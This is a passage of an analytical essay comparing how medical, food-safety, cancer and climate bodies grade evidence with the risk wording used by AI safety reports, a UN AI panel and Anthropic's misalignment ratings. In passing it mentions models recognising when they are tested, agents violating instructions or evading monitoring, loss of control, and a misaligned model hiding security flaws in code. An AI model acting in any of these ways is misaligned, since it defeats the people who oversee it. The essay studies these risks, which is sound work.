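Doctors and food regulators also have to act on uncertain findings, but they grade evidence differently from the IPCC, which uses two ratings. Medical reviewers mainly rate how good the evidence is. European food safety assessors include their doubts about the evidence in a single probability. The World Health Organization's cancer agency grades the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes.

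The main medical system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes as the most widely adopted way to rate certainty in systematic reviews and treatment guidelines. Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, according to how sure they can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. They start from a fixed level and move up or down for a short list of reasons, whereas IPCC authors have no formula for confidence.

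### From a question to a grade

Reviewers first specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative to it and the outcomes. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials may provide good evidence about pain and poor evidence about a rare side effect.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low certainty. In a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In an observational study, people who take vitamins may also exercise more, so researchers can't be sure which habit kept them healthy.

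Reviewers then look for problems that would lower the rating. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, lists five:

| Reason for rating down | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The staff who judged the results knew who had received the treatment |
| Imprecision | The studies were so small that the true effect could be large or zero |
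| Inconsistency | Some studies found a benefit, others found harm, and nobody knows why |
| Indirectness | The question is about children, but all the studies enrolled adults |
| Publication bias | Researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for a problem, or by two if the problem is very serious. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the association is large, if higher doses go with larger effects, or if suspected differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

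How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the question. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. In a review of trials, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers want to know only whether the drugs save any lives, they don't lower their certainty rating for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. If they want to know whether the drugs save at least 10 lives per 1,000 patients, they lower the rating by one level, because part of the interval is below 10. The same trials could provide high certainty for the weaker claim and moderate certainty for the stronger one. Helgeson and colleagues made a similar point about climate when they attached confidence to a statement instead of an outcome.

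Reviewers usually rate evidence down by two levels if the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, a lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, seemed to prevent 21 deaths per 1,000 people, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more.

Each level of certainty has standard wording. Reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain about the effect. "Likely" has no numerical definition here, so a reader who knows the IPCC's scale could wrongly take it to mean a probability of at least 66%.

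In 2025 the *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a seven-part series that updates the advice on how to use GRADE. According to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), two decades of separate papers had left users with outdated and poorly organised guidance. GRADE's developers had defined certainty as how confident they were that the estimates of an effect were correct. Core GRADE defines it as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, such as "at least 10 lives per 1,000", or within a particular range. This brings certainty closer to likelihood, because it now concerns whether a definite claim is true, though reviewers still don't express it as a number.

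### Weak evidence and strong recommendations

Rating the evidence and deciding what to do are separate steps in GRADE. As *Core GRADE 7* explains, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. High-certainty evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. For example, excellent trials might show that a drug slightly reduces pain and often causes nausea, and patients could reasonably differ over whether to take it.

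A panel can also make a strong recommendation without direct evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes antibody drugs that the World Health Organization recommended after they reduced deaths from covid-19 in trials in 2020 and 2021. The part of the virus that the antibodies attach to then changed in the omicron variant, and the drugs worked much less well against it in laboratory tests. The panel had no studies of the drugs in patients with omicron. It decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

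### One probability for food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food and farming. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out EFSA's current method. Its assessors must consider uncertainty in every assessment.

The assessors first check that the question is precise enough to have a true answer that someone could, in principle, find out. For example, they would ask "Does average daily intake exceed 2 milligrams?" rather than "Is this additive a concern?" They then list everything that could make the answer wrong, such as missing data, doubtful studies or a model that leaves something out. They can judge all of these together or estimate some separately and combine them.

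Assessors can sometimes combine upper limits on probabilities by adding them. Suppose they put the chance that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram at under 10%, and the chance that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day at under 5%. Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams a day only if the concentration, the amount eaten, or both are above those levels. The chance that intake exceeds 2 milligrams a day is therefore under 10% + 5% = 15%, even if the concentration and the amount eaten are related.

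The last step is to state the overall probability that the conclusion is true, allowing for as many of the listed uncertainties as possible. Assessors can give an exact figure, choose their own range or use EFSA's scale, which the table compares with the IPCC's:

| EFSA term | EFSA range | Range of the closest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | 95–100% |
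| Very likely | 90–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% | 0–5% |
| Almost impossible | 0–1% | 0–1% |

EFSA adapted its scale from the IPCC's. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* reports that EFSA's experts used the original IPCC scale in an opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical found in some plastics. They later changed the scale so that its ranges no longer overlap. EFSA's "likely" therefore excludes a 95% chance, which the IPCC's includes. Assessors must also print the range beside the word every time, the format that helped Budescu's readers.

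An assessor who feels very unsure can start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges she doesn't find credible. If she can't cross out any, she reports the question as "inconclusive".

Some scientists object to giving probabilities, saying that they lack the data or that such judgements are too subjective. Benford and colleagues answer that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if they have at least some relevant evidence, and that choosing and interpreting data takes judgement too. Another complaint is that numbers look too precise, to which they reply that an expert who thinks her range is too narrow should widen it. These are good replies to someone who refuses to give any number, but they don't show that the numbers are accurate.

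### What EFSA leaves unquantified

When assessors can't work out how much a particular doubt matters, they leave it out of the probability and describe it alongside the result, including its cause and what they have assumed about it. They must not call it "minor", "large" or "unlikely". Benford and colleagues reason that an assessor who can call a doubt minor knows something about its size, so she should include it in the probability.

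Under EFSA's rule, the IPCC would have to state next to its likely range for sea level in 2100 that the range assumes the effects of poorly understood ice processes stay small. The rule can't account for surprises, though, because assessors can list only the doubts they have thought of.

In a 2024 EFSA opinion, *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, experts used a model to estimate how much BSE (mad cow disease) infectivity would reach gelatine made from the bones of one infected animal. They then listed uncertainties that the model didn't cover and agreed on an overall probability that took them into account.

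In *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 opinion on chickens, each expert rated every conclusion by choosing one of three ranges (above 50%, above 66% or above 90%). The group then discussed the answers and agreed on one range. These ranges overlap, so the experts had in effect returned to terms like the IPCC's.

### How EFSA's method differs from the IPCC's

EFSA has no separate confidence rating. In the earlier example of drier summers, an IPCC team that doubts its model might report the model's result as "very likely, low confidence". EFSA would want the team's own probability of 72.5%, written as "likely (66–90% probability)", which a farmer could use without adjusting it.

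But a single number doesn't show whether a coin has been tested. Giving the untested coin a wider range wouldn't reliably show this either. In EFSA's method, a range covers the values an assessor might settle on with more time for the judgement, and new evidence could still move her well outside it. Readers can look for this information in the list of uncertainties, but no rating summarises it.

### "Probably carcinogenic"

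The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies chemicals, foods, jobs and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for these reviews, defines a cancer hazard as something capable of causing cancer and a cancer risk as the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. IARC identifies hazards even where the risk seems low.

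Its working groups look at studies of people, experiments on animals, and evidence about mechanisms, for example whether a chemical damages DNA. Evidence from people is "sufficient" if researchers have ruled out chance, bias and other causes with reasonable confidence, and "limited" if a causal link is credible but they haven't. The usual routes into each group are:

| Group | Classification | Usual basis |
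|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in people; or sufficient evidence in animals, plus strong evidence in exposed people of a mechanism typical of carcinogens |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of mechanism. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the three |
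| 3 | Not classifiable | The evidence fits no other group |

"Probably" indicates stronger evidence than "possibly", but neither word has a numerical meaning here. Group 3 often means that nobody has done enough research, and it doesn't mean that something is safe.

Many people have read the groups as a ranking of danger. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco smoking, and newspapers reported that bacon and sausages ranked alongside cigarettes. The evidence that both cause cancer was strong, but the risks were very different. The World Health Organization had to explain the difference, citing estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

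A similar confusion followed in 2023, when IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic". On the same day, a separate international committee that does assess risk left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. The two conclusions are compatible, but "possibly carcinogenic" sounds like a warning about drinking diet cola. IARC had tried to make its purpose clearer in 2019 by changing "risks" to "hazards" in the title of its series, but it kept the names of its groups.

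### Grading a trial of AI help

Most evidence about dangerous uses of AI comes from tests of the AI systems alone, so a randomised trial with people is unusual. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks, using harmless materials. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

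Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The risk ratio, which divides the first rate by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

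A GRADE reviewer would start at high certainty because this is a randomised trial, and would have little reason to lower the rating for bias. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers did lower the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

Imprecision is a much bigger problem. The internet group's success rate was 66 per 1,000. Applying the risk ratio and its interval to that rate gives 14 fewer successes per 1,000 with AI (interval 50 fewer to 107 more). Nobody has agreed on the smallest increase that would matter, so suppose it is 20 per 1,000. The best estimate is then "little or no difference", but the interval includes both an important decrease and an important increase. The reviewer would rate down by two levels, to low certainty.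 Any threshold below 50 per 1,000 would lead to the same rating.

The result looks different for one of the individual tasks, growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The usual approximation gives a risk ratio of 1.25, with an interval from about 0.97 to 1.60. The interval just includes 1, which means no effect, so a reviewer could rate the evidence down one level and write that the models "likely" helped. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

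These grades apply to people like the participants using mid-2025 models, which are now more than a year old. The covid antibodies are a close parallel because the virus changed after the trials. In that case, the panel had laboratory tests showing that the change mattered. For AI, the nearest equivalent is scores on biology tests, but Hong and colleagues found that strong scores may overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. GRADE users would call such a score a surrogate outcome, and Guyatt and colleagues consider surrogates the most worrying mismatch between the outcome studied and the one that matters.

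Real attackers differ from the participants too. Most participants were paid undergraduates, and they had a fully equipped laboratory. They didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do both, but might also have helpers and more than eight weeks. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous requests, so they may have been more helpful than the public versions. Some of these differences would make an attacker's task easier than the participants' and others would make it harder, and nobody knows which matters most.

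| Question | Imprecision | Indirectness | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did mid-2025 models help beginners complete the core tasks? | Down two | None | Low |
| Do newer models help beginners complete them? | Down two | Down one | Very low |
| Do newer models help real attackers make a virus? | Down two | Down two | Very low |

GRADE has no grade below "very low", so the last two questions get the same grade even though the trial is weaker evidence for the third. This grade is not reassuring, because it is just as compatible with a large effect as with none. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

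### When no trial is possible

Nobody can run a trial of AI catastrophe, and nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so a GRADE reviewer could only write that she is very uncertain. She could still grade evidence on smaller questions, such as whether a monitoring method reduces forbidden actions by AI agents. As with the covid antibodies, a government could take strong precautions based on indirect evidence if the benefits clearly outweighed the drawbacks.

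Epidemiologists have long objected to treating trials as the only good evidence. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning people to smoke. In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed things to consider in such cases, including how strong the association is, whether it appears in different populations, whether more exposure brings more disease, and whether a plausible mechanism exists. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, which revisits his list, notes that critics have also questioned GRADE's practice of ranking trials above other studies. The absence of trials alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss AI risk. However, researchers studying smoking had many thousands of cancer cases to compare. AI catastrophe offers no such cases, so most of Bradford Hill's considerations can't be applied, and the main one left is whether a plausible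 mechanism exists.

IARC's method makes the most use of that kind of evidence. A chemical can enter Group 2B on strong experimental evidence of mechanism alone, without any human cases. By analogy, experiments in which AI agents evade monitoring might justify calling advanced AI "possibly capable of causing a catastrophe". But IARC knows which mechanisms to look for because it can study substances known to cause cancer, and there is no confirmed cause of AI catastrophe to study. The public would also probably misread "possibly", as it did with aspartame.

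EFSA's assessors would want a definite question, such as whether AI will cause more than a billion deaths before 2100. If they couldn't rule out any probability, they would report "inconclusive". If they could agree only that the probability was below 33%, they would report that and list what they had left out, without calling any of it small. Agreeing on a single range would be the hard part. Suppose half of the experts put the probability below 1% and half put it between 10% and 33%. The group could report "0–33%", but readers wouldn't learn that no expert put the probability between 1% and 10%.

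## What wording do international and government AI assessments use?

The two main international assessments of AI describe its worst risks in phrases such as "may lead to", "could not exclude" and "no guarantees", mostly without probabilities. One is the International AI Safety Report, which originated at a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The other is a preliminary report published in July 2026 by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025.

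The two assessments are linked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two of the Safety Report's senior advisers also sit on the panel. The panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims. Both describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may find it too late to act. Similar wording about a risk in both assessments therefore doesn't amount to two independent judgements.

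### The International AI Safety Report

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts who comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but the writing team decides what goes in. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report isn't approved sentence by sentence by governments. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that governments wanted a clear understanding of AI risks so that institutions could act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Neither their introduction nor their account of how they worked sets out a scale for likelihood or confidence. They begin the chapter on risks by warning that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it is likely or severe. Readers therefore have to infer likelihood from the wording of each section.

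The word "likely" appears often, apparently in its everyday sense. Examples include the claims that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of mental work and that energy shortages will "likely" not stop developers from using more computing power before 2030.

#### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of these scenarios "varies greatly". Some experts consider them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe they could be.

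The two groups that Bengio and colleagues describe may disagree enormously about how likely the scenario is, or hardly at all. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion is worth taking whenever the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. An expert who puts the chance at one in 500 and another who puts it at one in two could therefore both say that the risk merits attention, and the first might also call the scenario implausible.

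The explanation of the disagreement is more useful. For loss of control to happen, AI systems must become able to undermine human control and be inclined to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions. A reader can ask a sceptic which one she doubts, though Bengio and colleagues don't report how many experts doubt each.

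One assessment describes loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This wording is close to the IPCC's category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, but is better because it doesn't suggest that the probability is low.

They are much firmer about the present. They write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", although these systems are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. (They considered evidence published before December 2025, and AI systems have improved since.) But they also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected, and that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that an AI system *cannot* do something dangerous. If tests can miss a capability, then a claim that systems lack it needs a confidence rating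 more than most claims do. The claim may well have been correct, but without a rating readers can't tell whether the writers thought the tests were good enough to establish it.

#### Biological misuse

The most prominent statement about biological weapons is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help novices develop such weapons. This explains why the companies took precautions, but it isn't an estimate of the risk. Like the IPCC's "cannot be ruled out", the phrase is compatible with a large effect or with none.

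Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virus experiments, and another in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They also cite earlier studies that found little or no effect, but those studies had small samples and tested models that are now old. Some experts argue that most novices would still be unable to obtain the materials and carry out the complex procedures.

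The overall judgement is harder to find. Under one heading, the evidence that AI gives people real help is "mixed". A few pages later, controlled studies and new tests "suggest" that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. The two statements are consistent, but a single confidence rating would have required the writers to judge how strong the combined evidence is.

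They also explain why the evidence is limited. A realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing its results could help an attacker. Governments also keep much of the relevant information secret. The lack of good studies therefore doesn't mean that the danger is small, and a reader who saw only "low confidence" would miss this.

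#### Cyber misuse

The wording on cyber attacks is more confident because attackers already use AI. Bengio and colleagues assess this use separately from its effect. They report "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in attacks. Whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain", because other things changed at the same time and better detection can look like an increase in attacks.

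They come closest to calibrated language in a table of trends between 2024 and 2025. For each kind of threat, it lists the evidence that attackers use AI, followed by a judgement of whether AI contributed to the trend:

| Threat | Evidence about AI | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Confirmed use in real operations | AI "very likely" contributed |
| Influence operations | Confirmed use in real operations | AI "likely" contributed |
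| Theft of data and passwords | Indications that AI can help attackers | AI's contribution appears limited and is likely secondary |
| Developing new attacks | Indications that AI can help attackers | AI appears to have contributed, but is likely secondary |

This resembles the IPCC's procedure, since the evidence comes before the likelihood and most of the judgements have a short reason. The phishing judgement has two reasons. Phishing is clearly within AI's capabilities, and several sources report multiple actors using AI. The judgement about influence operations has only the second kind of reason. The step from "likely" to "very likely" may therefore mean that the claim is more probable, or just that it has one more argument behind it. On the IPCC's scale, the step would raise the minimum probability from 66% to 90%.

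"Contributed" is also vague. According to one source in the table, attacks on people's online identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. If AI caused one percentage point of that rise, it contributed. The table is supposed to show whether AI contributed "materially", but nothing indicates whether one point is enough or ten are needed. The IPCC avoided this problem in 2007 by writing that greenhouse gases had very likely caused *most* of the recent warming. Attaching a number to "very likely" would not help much here until the writers specified how large a contribution they meant.

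#### Borrowed forecasts

The 2026 edition contains some probabilities, which come from other people's surveys. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The four OECD scenarios for AI progress by 2030 are all described as "plausible". That word would apply if each had a 25% chance, or if one had a 90% chance and the others shared the rest.

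The forecasts are easier to use than wording such as "some experts" and "others" because they show who disagrees, by how much, and how the answer depends on an assumption. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

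Another advantage of numerical forecasts is that readers can check them against results. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on the main part of the test had already reached 88% by the spring of 2026, though the two sets of problems may not match exactly. One result can't show that the experts were badly calibrated, because events with a 50% chance should happen half the time. But it does show that progress has run well ahead of their median forecast, which readers couldn't have determined if the experts had only called such progress "plausible".

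### The United Nations panel

The UN panel doesn't define any terms for likelihood or confidence. Its most serious warning is that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel doesn't define "catastrophic", and "may" implies only that the probability isn't zero. The examples that follow range from novices using AI for fraud to the difficulty of keeping control of autonomous systems, so readers can't tell which of them could end in catastrophe.

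The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and in the same sentence refers to accumulating evidence that they already do. The reference to evidence is more informative, because the lack of a guarantee is a weak claim on its own and applies equally to whether a bridge will stay up.

Bengio went further in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Researchers have observed disobedient agents, but not a catastrophe caused by AI. The statement doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, since someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept it.

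Some of the panel's statements make comparisons without giving a starting point. For example, the panel says the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. A threefold increase could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%, and a government would respond to these very differently. The panel's description of possible futures puts early AI agents in the "short term" and self-improving ones in the "long term" without giving years for either, so no one will be able to show that the forecast was wrong.

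The nearest thing to a confidence rating is a list, near the end, of areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list includes AI's effects on productivity, jobs and the environment, and the malicious use of biological and chemical technologies. On malicious use, the members state clearly that AI is progressively lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Loss of control isn't on the list. The omission may mean nothing, because the panel calls the list a set of examples, but a literal reader could conclude that the panel is confident in its conclusions about loss of control.

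### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The General Assembly asked the panel to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The members say that their report represents a "broad consensus" among them and that no member is expected to endorse every point. They describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". They don't identify the points they disagreed on.

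At the launch, Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, called the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. She also said that a group of 40 scientists builds "toward the center". The floor and the centre can be far apart. Suppose the members' estimates of some risk ran from 1% to 50%, with most of them near 10%. All of them could agree that the risk is at least 1%, which is the floor, while the centre would be about 10%. They could also all agree that it is at most 50%, but a report that gives only the minimum would leave that out. A statement that the harm "may" occur is compatible with any of these figures.

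The effect is clearest for loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that some experts consider it implausible. In July, the UN panel described the risk as growing and did not mention such experts. The evidence of the intervening months may have persuaded the doubters, the panel may have had none among its members, or the drafters may have left the disagreement out to save space. Readers have no ratings to compare, whereas when the IPCC changed its wording on the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, they could at least see that a confidence rating had replaced a likelihood term.

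The panel does report disagreement about the economy. It cites a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, forecasts that it will raise output by 5% to 7%, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. But it isn't clear why the forecasters disagree. Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI is heading. Yet the report he was presenting, citing the survey by Karger and colleagues, says that most of the disagreement remains when experts assume the same scenario for AI progress. These explanations can't both be right about the same experts, though Bengio may have had other economists in mind. The panel would probably have noticed the problem if it had set out each position and the reasons for it.

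A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel on these grounds in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the panel should make their disagreements visible. They ask it to publish how it assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. They also ask for "calibrated confidence and uncertainty language", so that readers can see how strong the evidence is behind *each* position. By contrast, an IPCC team gives a finding one confidence level, which reflects any disagreement. With a rating for each position, readers could see, for example, that one side of a dispute had experimental support and the other had only theoretical arguments.

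Their main concern is independence rather than wording. They point out that the panel warns against relying on safety tests designed by AI companies, yet rests many of its own claims on evidence from those companies or people close to them. They also question why catastrophic risk is so prominent, since this matches the research interests of some of the best-known members. Without a published method, they argue, readers can't tell whether the panel judged the subject to be important or happened to include people who already thought so. (Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

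The criticism is fair about catastrophic risk but a little harsh about the rest, given the range of economic forecasts. The panel also had little time. Ressa says its members were appointed in February and wrote the report in about six weeks. The first full report is due in 2027, with shorter briefs on particular subjects before then.

Calibrated terms would not be enough. The panel could truthfully state "very high confidence" that AI may lead to catastrophic outcomes, because the claim is so weak. The rating would make the sentence sound more alarming without adding information. To benefit from a scale, the panel would first have to write claims that could be false, such as that the best current methods fail to stop a certain kind of forbidden action in at least one test in ten.

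### A fixed scale over two years

British intelligence analysts apply their fixed probability yardstick to AI. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more. A 2025 assessment covers the period to 2027.

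Such a short horizon makes it much easier to give a probability. The analysts could start from tools that attackers were already using and estimate how quickly those tools would spread. Someone assessing the risk of losing control of AI has no past cases and no date to work with, and the relevant systems may not exist yet.

A short horizon should also let readers check the forecast soon. The two years ended in January 2026, and the next month Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was still uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. The analysts may have been right, and they may have had secret evidence, but the public can't score a 95% forecast without being able to establish whether the event happened. A forecast about something countable, such as how many organisations report attacks in which investigators find AI-written code, would have been easier to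 score, though of less interest to ministers.

The table compares these assessments with the IPCC's:

| Assessment | Defined likelihood terms | Confidence | Horizon | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | None in the introduction or account of methods | Prose, with a list of evidence gaps for each risk | 2030 for capabilities; no date for loss of control | "Some experts" and "others"; numbers for a few forecasts |
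| United Nations panel, July 2026 | None | A list of areas without confident conclusions | Short, medium and long term, mostly undated | "Broad consensus"; a range of economic forecasts |
| UK intelligence assessments | Seven terms | High, moderate or low | About two years for AI and cyber attacks | Usually one agreed judgement |
| IPCC, 2021 | Ten terms | Five levels | To 2100 and beyond, for each emissions scenario | Rated as low, medium or high agreement |

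### Why do the AI assessments have no scale?

The UN panel doesn't explain why it uses no scale. At the launch, its co-chairs did explain why it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio said that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. This is a good reason to keep governments out of the drafting, but not to avoid probability terms, since calling an outcome "unlikely" doesn't recommend a policy.

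Bengio also stressed how uncertain the future of AI is. He described several plausible scenarios, including one in which AI soon stops improving and one in which it speeds up its own development. Some people in AI companies think the second could begin within 18 months to two years, and he called himself "agnostic" about that. Someone this uncertain might well decline to give a probability, but Bengio didn't cite uncertainty as the panel's reason. Uncertainty also isn't a reason to omit confidence ratings, which exist for findings that are hard to quantify.

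Any further explanation is inference. Choosing a scale and training 40 people to use it would have taken much of the six weeks the panel had. Undefined words also make agreement easier, as they did for Sherman Kent's board. Some members may have feared that newspapers would quote a probability of catastrophe without its conditions, as happened with projections from the highest emissions pathway. The panel may also be at an early stage, as the IPCC was when it published its first report without a common system for expressing uncertainty.

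Either group could have used a scale without publishing a probability of catastrophe. The IPCC lets authors report only evidence and agreement when they know too little to say more. The UN panel could have described the evidence and agreement on loss of control in one sentence, which would have required its members to find out whether they agreed.

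## How do AI developers and evaluators word their risk judgements?

AI developers rate the risks of their own systems in short phrases such as "very low". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated the risk from misalignment in nearly the same words since October 2025, so readers can compare the ratings across models. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. For example, a misaligned model that writes much of an organisation's code might hide security flaws in it.

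Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave the first of these ratings. Later ones appear in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all its models, and in its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and safety tests:

| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
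| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic defines the danger more precisely than the rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal what they do. Such a system might take actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic calls this risk very low but gives no number, range or time period.

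The comparisons with earlier models help a little. In February, Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low". In April, it acknowledged that the risk was higher for Mythos Preview but kept the term. It did the same in its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. "Very low" therefore covers at least two levels of risk, and readers can't tell how far apart they are. Anthropic has also confused the terms itself. The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card first gave the risk as "low", and on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the rest of the document. If the terms had ranges, readers could have judged how much the mistake mattered.

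The reasons behind the ratings are easier to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets them out as separate claims about what experience with earlier models suggests and what the alignment tests found. These claims serve much the same purpose as the IPCC's traceable account. Anthropic avoids the term "safety case" for these documents because, as one of its researchers explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, other industries base safety cases on decades of statistics about how often things fail.

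The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the true risk keeps rising while its label stays the same, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety. He is right about the evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, an average of 2.55%. A year without a disaster lowers that average only to 2.49%. His claim that the risk is rising is harder to check, because it depends on AI capabilities improving faster than alignment techniques.

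### From "very low" to "low"

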